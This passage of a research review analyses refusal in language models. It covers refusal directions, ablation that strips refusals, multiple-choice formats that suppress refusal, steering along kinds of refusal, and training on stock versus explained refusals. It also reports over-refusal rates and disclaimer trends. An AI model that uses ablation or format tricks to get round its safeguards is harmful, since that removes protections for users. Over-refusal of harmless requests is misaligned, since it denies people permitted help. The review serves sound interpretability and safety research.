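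The cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open-ended form, adding this instruction to the multiple-choice prompt cut the probability of the token that normally opens a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. A sentence that merely described the task as multiple choice left it at 0.34–0.52. The effect was similar across three phrasings of the instruction, whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user's message.

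Some of this drop occurs because an instruction to write A, B, C or D moves probability onto those letters and away from tokens such as "I". Epifantsev and colleagues therefore also measured the refusal signal inside the model. At layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction was about 0.11–0.12 for open-ended questions that the model usually refused and 0.035–0.038 for their multiple-choice versions. It was about 0.03 for harmless control prompts and about 0.34 for a reference set of harmful prompts.

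This is better evidence that the format weakens the refusal signal, but a cosine also depends on the activation's length. If the letter instruction adds a large component in another direction, the cosine falls even when the projection h·r stays the same. Comparing the projections would show whether the refusal signal itself weakened. In Qwen3-8B, the cosines were close to zero in both formats and came from few refused questions, so they add little evidence.

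Epifantsev and colleagues found some causal support by switching off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama-3.1-8B. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. The refusal probability was still far below the 0.5 seen without the letter instruction, so these heads explain only part of the suppression. The same intervention did not restore refusal in Qwen3-8B.

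Multiple-choice scores on hazardous questions measure what a model knows, not whether it would refuse to share it. They are weaker evidence about style in general, because a one-letter reply leaves no room for a refusal, while a casual or formal reply can either help or decline.

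## Evidence from the wording of refusals

A model can decline a request in many ways, such as calling the request illegal, pointing out that it is only a program, or asking what the user means. If one direction controlled whether a model refuses and others controlled only how it words the refusal, the decision and the style would be separable in this setting. Researchers have tested this by estimating a direction for each kind of refusal and comparing their effects.

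### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues collected prompts for eleven kinds of refusal from four public datasets. Seven concern content that a developer might prohibit, such as hate speech, help with crime or unqualified professional advice. The other four concern requests that a model cannot properly fulfil, because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat it as a person. They used Gemma-2-9B, 8-billion-parameter Llama models and Qwen-7B.

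Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts that call for a refusal and on 32 harmless ones, measured at a template token just before the reply. In Gemma, the cosines between directions for different kinds of refusal ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Joad and colleagues call 0.4–0.6 typical, and the median of their 55 pairs is 0.57, but nearly half the pairs are above 0.6. Directions estimated for the same kind of refusal from different samples of prompts had average cosines of 0.96–0.99, so the differences between kinds aren't estimation noise. The directions fell into two clusters, one for prohibited content and one for requests the model cannot fulfil.

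Joad and colleagues checked whether the directions reflected the topics of the prompts instead of the kind of refusal. They had a language model label each prompt's subject and grouped the labels into 18 domains. All eleven kinds of refusal covered many domains, including politics and law. Topic alone therefore can't explain the geometry, although the mix of topics varied between kinds.

Adding different directions produced different refusals. The table quotes part of one reply for each of four directions. In each case, the user had asked either how to steal money from an old lady or why the model had hit them.

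| Kind of refusal behind the direction | Wording of the steered reply |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate topics | "It is morally reprehensible and illegal to steal from an elderly person" |
| Unqualified advice | "I am not a lawyer, and I cannot provide legal advice" |
| Treating the model as a person | "I am not a person, I don't have feelings or thoughts" |
| Incomplete requests | "I'm sorry, I don't know what that means" |

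These replies are selected examples. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a similar effect on a matched pair of prompts. Adding a direction for knowledge-based refusals produced more language about missing knowledge, while adding a direction for safety-based refusals produced more language about harm. The increase in refusal rate from either direction varied between model families.

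Joad and colleagues also counted the reasons Gemma gave for refusing when steered. They had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts used to build a direction, to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. They then rebuilt the direction, added it to Gemma, and classified its replies to 50 harmful requests. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited the model's abilities or identity rose from 6 to 26. For example, when asked about human taxidermy, the unsteered model called it illegal, while the steered model replied that an AI cannot perform taxidermy.

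Of the other five rewrites, three raised the number of safety-based refusals only from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two had no measurable effect. The experiment also compared steered replies with unsteered ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rewriting. Steering with the original direction at the same strength would have been a better baseline. The experiment shows that a direction can strongly change the stated reason for a refusal, but only one of the six did.

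### Whether the model refuses

Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly differ in how a model refuses, because adding any of them has nearly the same effect on whether it refuses. They tested this on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the model refused half of each set without steering, and used WildGuard to judge the replies.

At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse 98–100% of the harmful requests and 88–100% of the harmless ones. In Llama, most directions also came close to 100%, but the incomplete-request direction reached only 65% and 70%. These results can't show that the directions are equivalent, because a model that refuses almost everything gets the same score whichever direction caused the refusals. The results at lower strengths are more informative, and the table gives their range across the eleven directions in Gemma.

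| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

The directions differ widely in how strongly they cause refusal. At a strength of 30, over-refusal was 38–40% for the four directions based on requests the model cannot fulfil and 82% for the unqualified-advice direction. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the results become nearly identical only at high strength, where they reach a limit, but maintain that all the directions trade refusal against over-refusal in much the same way.

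Some of the figures support them. The hate-speech direction at a strength of 30 and the direction for treating the model as a person at 60 both produced about 65% over-refusal, and the model refused 98% and 100% of harmful requests, respectively. But the model already refused at least 89% of harmful requests at the lowest strength, which left little room for the directions to differ. The over-refusal rates of 20–29% are also hard to reconcile with the unsteered model's 50%, because adding a refusal direction should not halve over-refusal. This part of the experiment may have used different prompts or scoring.

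A second set of results avoids both problems. For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of ten sparse autoencoder latents that were active more often on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones, then steered Gemma along the average. At a moderate steering strength, the direction for inappropriate topics raised refusal of harmful requests from 50% to 77% and left over-refusal at 49%. The direction for abilities the model lacks raised refusal of harmful requests only to 58% and over-refusal to 56%. Each rate is based on 100 requests, so its sampling error is about five percentage points, too small to explain the 19-point gap in refusal of harmful requests. Before the effect saturates, the choice of direction therefore changes which requests the model refuses as well as how it words its refusals.

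The judge may also make the directions look more alike than they are. WildGuard's labels matched the human labels for 96.3% of the 401 XSTest replies on which all three annotators agreed, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. But WildGuard also classified some requests for clarification as refusals, including one that asked what food a friend liked before recommending a restaurant.

Steering along the incomplete-request direction produces replies such as "I don't know what that means." These leave the user without an answer, but the model may simply have failed to interpret the request. If the judge puts refusal, confusion and clarification in one category, a high refusal rate can mean different things for different directions. The judge was checked against human labels on XSTest replies, not on the steered replies it later scored.

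### Removing a direction

Ablation gave less uniform results than steering. Joad and colleagues pooled harmful and unanswerable requests of all eleven kinds and measured how many refusals disappeared when they ablated one direction. Ablating the general safety direction, estimated from the WildGuardMix dataset, removed only 1.8–14.1% of refusals. Ablating the best direction for each model removed 69.5–87.1%.

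One possible explanation is that refusal has several mechanisms, so removing them all requires a direction estimated from several kinds of refusal. The table compares directions estimated from different prompts, which tests this explanation. The last two rows are averages over five random samples.

| Prompts used to estimate the direction | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 1.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
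| WildGuardMix, selected by the dataset's refusal labels | 75.8% | 60.5% | 87.1% |
| Three prompts of each of the eleven kinds | 45.8% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| Short questions of all kinds that drew a crisp refusal | 78.9% | 65.5% | 51.4% |

The first two directions came from the same dataset, with the same method and number of prompts, yet the second removed far more refusals than the first. It also did better than the direction based on all eleven kinds. So variety was neither necessary nor sufficient, and the choice of prompts within a dataset mattered more. In Qwen-7B, even five samples drawn by the same rule gave results from 17% to 64%. The Llama figures may be too high, because that test used requests that a Qwen model had refused, and Llama might have answered some of them without ablation.

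Some kinds of refusal were easier to remove than others. In Gemma, the most effective direction removed 97% of refusals of prohibited content but only 41% of refusals of requests the model cannot fulfil. A single direction seems to account for most refusals of prohibited content, while many of the others depend on something else. This fits the refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found, in which several directions each control refusal.

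Removing refusal features can also change the form of a refusal without producing an answer, as Khindkar and Povarova found for questions about the model itself. They also removed 250 sparse autoencoder latents at a late layer of Gemma-2-9B and had a judge model sort the replies to harmful requests. Formal refusals fell from 100% to 75% of replies. Another 15% changed the subject or reframed the request, and only the remaining 10% did neither.

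The latents with the largest role also changed with depth. At layer 9 they mostly represented procedures, such as step-by-step guides, and at layer 31 they represented apologies and safety warnings. A direction taken from a late layer may therefore contain more of a refusal's wording than one taken from an early layer.

### Shared and style-specific latents

Why do directions that point different ways all raise refusal? Joad and colleagues looked for an answer in Gemma's sparse autoencoder latents. For each kind of refusal, they scored every latent by

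score = share of refused prompts on which it is active − share of answered prompts on which it is active

and listed the 1,000 highest-scoring of the 16,384 latents at each of three layers. At layer 9, 591 latents appeared in all eleven lists, and only about 1,400 appeared in any. If each list were a random draw of 1,000 from those 1,400, only about 34 latents would appear in all of them. The shared core shrank to 517 latents at layer 20 and 421 at layer 31. An appendix gives 878–893 instead, but this can't be right, because some pairs of lists have only 731–787 latents in common.

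Joad and colleagues call the remaining latents a long tail, tied to particular styles and domains. At layer 31, the incomplete-request list had 106 latents that appeared in no other list, while the hate-speech list had six. On their account, all refusal directions share much of the same core, so adding any of them makes the model refuse more often, while the tail affects the wording.

The method could have produced part of the shared core, because ten of the eleven kinds used harmless prompts from the same pool. Any latent that was rarely active on that pool would score well in all ten lists. The shared pool is unlikely to explain the whole core, though, because the XSTest list used its own harmless prompts and still overlapped with the others about as much.

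It is less clear that the core represents refusal, because the usual direction also captures harm. Joad and colleagues estimated another direction by comparing harmless requests the model refused with harmless requests it answered. Its cosine with the usual direction was only about 0.10. The same comparison among harmful requests gave a direction with a cosine of 0.47. Much of the usual direction therefore seems to reflect the kind of request the model received. But harm can't account for all of the core, since the same latents appear in the lists for incomplete and unanswerable requests.

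The evidence that the tail controls style is weaker. GPT-4 labelled each latent based on the prompts that activated it most, so labels such as "visual art request" describe what the user wanted rather than how the model replied. The labels also depended on the dataset. GPT-4 labelled one latent "Missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data and "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime. Joad and colleagues attribute this to latents having several meanings, but GPT-4 may also have been describing whatever the prompts had in common.

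Another analysis in the paper, which gave the labeller both prompts and replies, found latents associated with legal and professional disclaimers, and others associated with the statement that the model is an AI without a body. These latents are closer to style, but none of the experiments tested the core-and-tail account directly by steering a single tail latent to see whether the wording changed while the refusal rate stayed fixed.

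### Safety training and the first few words

Part of the shared direction may come from the refusals that developers use in training, because these nearly all begin the same way. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* tested two older chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

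These openings strongly affect the rest of the reply. When the researchers made base models begin their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful-compliance rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma-7B. The base models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that such an apology rarely leads into instructions. Safety training can therefore greatly reduce harmful compliance just by making the opening more likely. Consistent with this, when the chat and base models were given harmful answers, their predictions differed most for the first few tokens and much less afterward.

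A model's wording and its decision to refuse are hard to separate at the start of a reply. "I cannot" is a stylistic choice, since the model could have refused with "Nope", but once the model has written it, a refusal becomes much more likely. A change of tone that made such stock openings less likely could therefore also make refusals less likely, unless the model had learned another way to refuse.

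The dependence on first words results from training and can be reduced. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training lowered the probability of each token in an unsafe reply. Training in stages lowered these probabilities about three times as much in total as a standard method did, and 2.7 times as much between tokens 20 and 100.

A model's internal harm signal can last throughout a reply, even when its behaviour depends heavily on how the reply opens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the formatting tokens that normally precede a reply into the middle of one. Activations at these tokens separated harmful from harmless text much better than activations at the reply's own tokens, and the separation improved as the reply went on. This resembles the gap Zhao and colleagues found between harm judgments and refusal, since the model can keep representing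 harm after it has started to answer.

### How repeated openings could create a single direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, explains how uniform openings could concentrate refusal in one direction. Suppose a developer trains a model to begin its reply to a harmful request with token r. The training loss for that token is −log p(r), where p(r) is the probability the model gives it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the final activation is

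g = Wp − w_r

where w_r is the output vector for token r, and Wp is the average of all the tokens' output vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. Lowering the loss means moving the activation against g, which pushes it towards w_r. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", every example pushes towards the same vector.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. For a matrix M with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how far its rows extend along successive perpendicular directions, it is

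sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and k if they spread equally over k perpendicular directions.

Now take a matrix E with one row for each training refusal and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. If there are N refusals and the commonest first token opens c of them, then

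sr(E) = N / c

No row has a 1 in more than one column, so the columns are perpendicular, and each column's squared length is the number of refusals that begin with its token. These counts are therefore the squared singular values. They add up to N, and the largest is c.

If all 80 refusals in a dataset open with "I", the stable rank is 80/80 = 1. If 16 different tokens open five refusals each, it is 80/5 = 16. If "I" opens 40 refusals and 15 other tokens open the remaining 40, it is 80/40 = 2. Rare alternatives therefore change the stable rank little when one opening dominates.

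The lemma describes the training targets, not the activations, so Labunets tested the link between the two in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from Ai2. One experiment paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals and varied the number of different first tokens across the refusals from one to 16. The stable rank of the gradients generally rose with the number of first tokens, and it was about twice as high at layer 7 as at layer 15. The variety of first tokens therefore affected the middle layers, where refusal directions usually work best.

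In another experiment, researchers took a single small training step and measured how the activations moved. A step towards one of the model's own refusals moved them along the refusal direction on average, while a step towards a compliant answer or a random English word moved them the opposite way. A random word has nothing to do with agreeing to help, so the refusal direction probably reflects the usual opening of a refusal as well as the decision. However, the main axis of these movements only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average absolute cosine of 0.56 at layer 7.

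### The test on chemistry prompts

If repeated openings concentrate refusal in one direction, ablating that direction should be less effective after training on varied openings. Labunets fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts that it had previously answered. Each version of the training data used the same prompts, but the refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, each equally often. For each version, Labunets took the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the prompts, so that the models were comparable before ablation.

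More openings led to a higher stable rank in the activations and a smaller drop in refusal after ablation. Labunets also followed two of the versions throughout training. The largest drop in the refusal rate was 0.55 with eight openings and 0.375 with 16. The direction of the effect matches the theory, but the estimate of its size is rough because, on 40 prompts, these drops are 22 and 15 refusals, a difference of seven.

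The experiment used a single small model that had already been through safety training, so it doesn't show how a refusal direction first forms. Each training step used one example, whereas ordinary training averages over many. The theory covers only supervised training on the first token, but many developers also use reinforcement learning. Labunets estimated and ablated each direction on the same prompts and didn't test whether ablating several directions would overcome the added variety.

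Repeated openings can't be the whole explanation either. The signal that Arditi and colleagues found in base models predates any training on stock refusals, and refusal directions transfer between languages whose replies begin with different tokens. Uniform openings may instead make the link between that earlier signal and refusal narrower and therefore easier to remove.

### Training on reasons instead of stock refusals

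The wording of training refusals also affects which requests a model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful ones. They split each refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons for refusing. They then trained versions of each model on different combinations of these parts. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B, after this training, answered requests from two test sets of harmful requests and two of harmless requests that sound harmful.

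| Training refusals | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement alone | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Stock statement, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Reasons, then stock statement | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
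| Reasons alone | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Removing the stock refusal statement from the training responses and keeping only the reasons greatly reduced over-refusal but had little effect on compliance with harmful requests. A model trained on both the statement and the reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, whereas one trained on the reasons alone gave cheerful instructions. The second model still declined to explain how to blow up a house, saying that it was illegal and dangerous. Kim and Kim scored the replies with a judge model, which can recognise a refusal that has no stock phrase.

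Safety under adversarial prompts did not depend on the stock statement either. Averaged over four benchmarks, the harmful-compliance rate was 20% with reasons alone, 21% with both parts, and 25% with the statement alone. The pattern was similar for Mistral-7B.

The "Thank you for asking!" result suggests that a repeated opening causes over-refusal even if it doesn't express refusal. The phrase is friendly, but in this training data it always preceded an explanation of why a request was harmful. A model could therefore learn to produce it whenever a prompt contained alarming words, and then continue with a refusal. Using 15 varied statements reduced over-refusal, but less than removing the statement altogether. An opening's effect on refusal seems to depend partly on how consistently it appears in refusals, as well as on its meaning.

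Kim and Kim also examined which words in a prompt affected the model's first token, using 79 harmless XSTest prompts. They judged that the model trained on reasons responded mainly to meaningful parts of the request in 78 prompts, compared with seven for the model trained on both parts. That second model responded mainly to a risky word such as "kill" in 48 prompts.

To test this link directly, they trained five models that each saw the stock statement only when a harmful prompt contained one chosen word. Each model then answered fewer harmless prompts containing its word than a model trained on reasons alone did. The rate was 72% instead of 88% for "shoot", and 76% instead of 82% for "kill". The largest difference was for "money", at 36% instead of 60%, but the other four models also answered only 42% of those prompts, so most of that difference was not specific to the word. With 50 prompts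 per word, the smaller effects are uncertain.

The same pattern appeared without fine-tuning. Kim and Kim gave base models a few example conversations in the prompt, two of them about safety. Llama-3.1-8B answered 81% of the harmless XSTest prompts when the safety examples gave only reasons, compared with 52% when the examples also included a stock statement. So the wording of refusals can change a model's decisions even when its weights stay fixed. However, these base models had little or no safety training, and commercial chat models are trained on far more examples of refusal.

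Longer, explained refusals may also be harder to remove. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) fine-tuned models on such refusals and found that they still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after the refusal direction was ablated. This result agrees with Labunets's theory that varied training refusals spread refusal over more directions, but these refusals differed from the usual ones in length and content as well as in their openings.

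The added protection seems to make refusal less separable from other behaviour. After ablation, the models trained on explained refusals lost more general ability than ordinary models did, and none of the explained-refusal models remained fully coherent. With stock refusals, ablation can remove refusal while leaving most other behaviour intact, but refusal is tied to fixed wording. With explained refusals, refusal depends less on fixed wording, and its signal overlaps more with the activity needed for ordinary writing.

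## Evidence on caveats and disclaimers

A caveat is a warning, hedge or disclaimer that a model adds to an answer it still gives. Caveats fall between style and refusal because they change how an answer reads but often use the words of a refusal, and the same features of a request may trigger both. There are at least three kinds of caveat, and each resembles a kind of refusal.

| Kind of caveat | Example | Similar refusal |
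|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about facts | "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1962" | "I don't know" |
| Warning of danger | "Switch off the power before touching the wiring" | "That's dangerous, so I can't help" |
| Disclaimer of professional standing | "I'm not a doctor, but this sounds like a cold" | "I'm not a doctor, so I can't advise you" |

Developers often want fewer caveats because users find them tedious. If caveats and refusals depend on the same signal, training a model to drop caveats could also weaken its refusals. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of how models decline to answer, counts a cautious answer with a disclaimer as a form of abstention, which assumes that caveats and refusals are related.

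### A direction for expressed doubt

Uncertainty is the only kind of caveat with a well-tested direction of its own. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define the verbal uncertainty of an answer U to a question C as

VU = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

where P is the claim in the answer and the probability is the one a listener would give it. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has a higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". In practice, a larger model scored the answers.

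Ji and colleagues asked models trivia questions with a prompt that encouraged them to express doubt, then ranked the questions by how much doubt the answers expressed on average. At each layer, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation for the lowest-ranked questions from the mean for the highest-ranked, using the last token of each question. The directions from three trivia datasets had high cosine similarity from the middle layers onward. Adding the direction made Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less.

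The doubt a model expresses only partly matches its actual uncertainty. To estimate actual uncertainty, Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy across groups. The entropy is 0 if every answer agrees and about 0.69 if the answers split evenly between two meanings. Its average correlation with expressed doubt was 0.28–0.34 in the three smaller models and 0.60 in Llama-3.1-70B. The entropy measure lowers these correlations somewhat, because a model that always replies "I don't know" expresses a lot of doubt but has low entropy.

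They then used the direction to correct overconfidence. When a detector flagged an answer as probably wrong, they added the direction with a strength equal to the gap between actual and expressed uncertainty. The table shows shares of all questions, averaged over the three datasets. "Declined" covers any reply that doesn't answer the question.

| Model | Wrong and confident | Wrong but hedged | Declined |
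|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 0% → 3.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 0% → 6.3% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 0% → 8.5% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 0% → 3.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

The method was meant to add nuance to answers rather than suppress them, but in three of the four models it raised the share of declined questions more than the share of hedged errors. So steering towards doubt produces refusals, at least of the "I don't know" kind.

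The way Ji and colleagues estimated the direction may explain part of this. Replies that decline to answer score very high on verbal uncertainty, and the models rarely hedged in their ordinary output. The high-scoring group may therefore have contained many declined questions, in which case the direction mixes hedging with declining. A cleaner estimate would contrast hedged answers with confident ones and leave out declined questions.

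### From "I don't know" to "I won't help"

Ji and colleagues tested only trivia, so their results don't show whether expressed doubt affects refusals of harmful requests. Two later studies compare refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to harm, and report very different cosine similarities between the two.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of prompts that differ in one phrase. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name in a question with an invented one. For harm, they replaced a harmful act in a request with a harmless one. In Qwen3-4B, the missing-knowledge and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.19 at the layers where each steered best.

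Despite this low cosine, steering along either direction affected both kinds of refusal. When asked who played an invented film character, the unsteered model wrote that it didn't recall the character, but it made up an actress after Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm-based direction. A third direction, for ambiguous questions, affected refusals due to missing knowledge but not refusals of harmful requests.

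*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports cosines of 0.70–0.79 between the two directions across three models and a retrained version of each. At least two differences from Itai and colleagues' study could have raised these figures. The cosines come from the layer where the two directions agreed most. The analysis also kept only prompts that all six models refused and matched controls that all six answered, so the decision to refuse contributes to both directions. Itai and colleagues' model, by contrast, still answered some of the questions about invented names.

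A probe trained on safety refusals and their controls classified the knowledge-based prompts with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge-based refusals reached only 58–63% on the safety prompts, where guessing would score 50%. The signal for missing knowledge therefore seems to carry less information about safety refusals than the safety signal carries about knowledge-based ones.

These results make an indirect link between hedging and safety refusal plausible. Steering a model towards doubt makes it output "I don't know" more often, and that response shares some of its mechanism with safety refusal. Neither study tested answers that include a hedge.

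### Counting medical disclaimers

Models have become much less likely to add a disclaimer that they are not qualified professionals. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 medical questions, three times each. The average share of replies with a disclaimer was 26.3% for 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. This decline might suggest that models can lose caveats without losing refusals.

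The yearly averages combine very different rates across models and topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, added disclaimers to 80.7% of replies about mental health but 0.3% of those about medication safety. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash added disclaimers to 57.2% of replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.5%.

Sharma and colleagues report that models added disclaimers to 19.6% of their replies to questions about medical images in 2023 and to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26–69% of its replies, depending on the type of image, and the average for the four models from 2025 would be about 10%.

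A reply counted as having a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional. "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count, so a model that switched from "I'm not a doctor" to "see a doctor about this" would appear to have stopped adding caveats.

The study can't show how disclaimers relate to refusal, because it didn't count refusals separately. It searched for phrases such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", which can introduce an answer or replace one, so some of the decline could reflect fewer refusals. Even if refusals of harmful requests stayed constant over the same years, that wouldn't show that the two behaviours were originally unconnected, because developers could have trained them separately.

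One result suggests that models add disclaimers more often when the stakes of a request are higher. They added them more often for high-risk images, such as mammograms with suspicious findings, than for low-risk ones. Refusal also depends on perceived harm, so a common cause could make disclaimers and refusals rise together even if neither affects the other.

Disclaimers and refusals may also share an opening. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) decomposed a refusal direction into sparse autoencoder latents and found mostly features of register. The direction's causal effect came through the opening word "As", which only one latent produced. "As an AI" can begin either a disclaimer or a refusal, such as the unqualified-advice refusals that Joad and colleagues studied. Steering along such a direction might therefore increase both just by making that opening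 more likely.

### Warnings of danger

Warnings have the most obvious connection to refusal, since both can follow from a judgment that something is harmful, but there is little direct evidence. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that several latents contributing to refusal appear to represent caution or a need for approval. Weakening such latents made models comply more. However, "caution" may describe the request rather than the reply, as with the latent labels that Joad and colleagues used.

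Khindkar and Povarova observed warnings both with and without a formal refusal. When they strengthened latents associated with harmful requests, Gemma-2-9B refused 8 of 50 harmless questions, in one case warning that learning a language was potentially dangerous. When they removed such latents at a late layer, some refusals changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings such as "This is a dangerous request", but the model didn't necessarily answer the user.

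### Training for graded answers

The boundary between a caveat and a refusal is even less clear in models trained to give partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending largely on the apparent intent of the request. The new method is based on assessing the model's reply instead of the user's intent.

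The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out restricted detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply with

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general answer with safety advice scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer. Helpfulness can be indirect, so an explanation of the risks or a safer alternative also earns reward.

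Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The new training made replies to ambiguous requests safer and kept safety similar for clearly harmless or malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal acts. Safe replies to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers judged a separate sample about illegal behaviour and rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the new version's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old version's in 30%.

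Refusal is no longer binary in such a model, as the helpfulness scale shows. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety information 2, a partial answer or useful alternative 3, and a full answer 4. Suppose that of 100 replies, 20 score 1, 30 score 2, and 50 score higher. The refusal rate is 20% if only bare refusals count, but 50% if replies with only safety information count too. A refusal direction estimated from "refused" and "answered" requests would also depend on whether the researcher counted replies that scored 2 as refusals.

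The study didn't measure activations or how often caveats appear, so it doesn't show whether caveats share a direction with refusal. The training could even strengthen a connection between the two, because it rewards the model for explaining risks when it withholds details. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to steer refusals towards explanations and alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. This would require the decision to refuse to be at least partly separable from how the refusal is written.

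### Rubrics that combine caveats with refusal

Some scoring rules assume that refusals and caveats are linked, so their scores can't be used to test for a link. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) had a judge model score misalignment from 0 to 100. Its instructions assign 20–29 points to slightly softer refusals and to missing caveats or warnings, and 30–39 points to clearer cases of either. When unsure between two bands, the judge must choose the higher one.

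If a developer fine-tunes a model to be terse, and it drops its warnings but still refuses every harmful request, this rubric could give it the same score as a model whose refusals have weakened. This ambiguity doesn't explain Gulati and Raval's main result, an average score of about 71 after training on harmful data, because 71 is far above the score bands where the ambiguity occurs. It would matter much more in a study of tone, where most changes are likely to be small.

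Counting hedged replies as refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) tested small models on 75 biology prompts. Gemma 2 2B hedged on all 22 of the most hazardous prompts and refused none, so a benchmark that counts anything short of full compliance as a refusal would give it a perfect score. Llama 3.2 1B refused 91% of the same prompts and never hedged. This suggests that hedging and refusal can occur separately, but the evidence is weak because DeLeeuw did the work in a weekend and a bug initially labelled 29 of Gemma's 75 replies as refusals. Those replies were then relabelled with a phrase-based rule.

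### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured the angle between a direction for caveats on answers and the direction for refusing harmful requests, or tested whether changing one affects the other. This gap also affects how to interpret persona vectors, because researchers built at least one of them partly from prompts that ask the model not to add caveats.

A suitable experiment would estimate a separate direction for each kind of caveat. The researcher could give a model the same harmless questions with two instructions of similar length, one asking for a particular caveat and the other for a neutral addition, such as an example. The model should answer fully in both cases, so that the two sets of answers don't differ in refusal. The researcher would then steer the model along the estimated direction without either instruction. If this didn't change how often the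 caveat appears, the direction might represent only the instruction.

The researcher would estimate the refusal direction at the same layer and token position as the caveat directions, then calculate its cosine similarity with each of them. Shuffled labels would provide a floor for these values, and repeated estimates would provide a ceiling. The more important test is steering in both directions on harmful and harmless requests, including borderline ones that the model refuses about half the time, with random vectors as a control. Judges would label caveats and refusals separately, and humans would check the labels on steered replies.

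Steering along the refusal direction and counting caveats would test the reverse effect, but the intervention also changes which requests the model answers, and only answers can contain caveats. If ablating the direction makes a model answer riskier requests, its caveat rate could rise because those answers need more warnings. The comparison should therefore use requests that the model answers both with and without the intervention.

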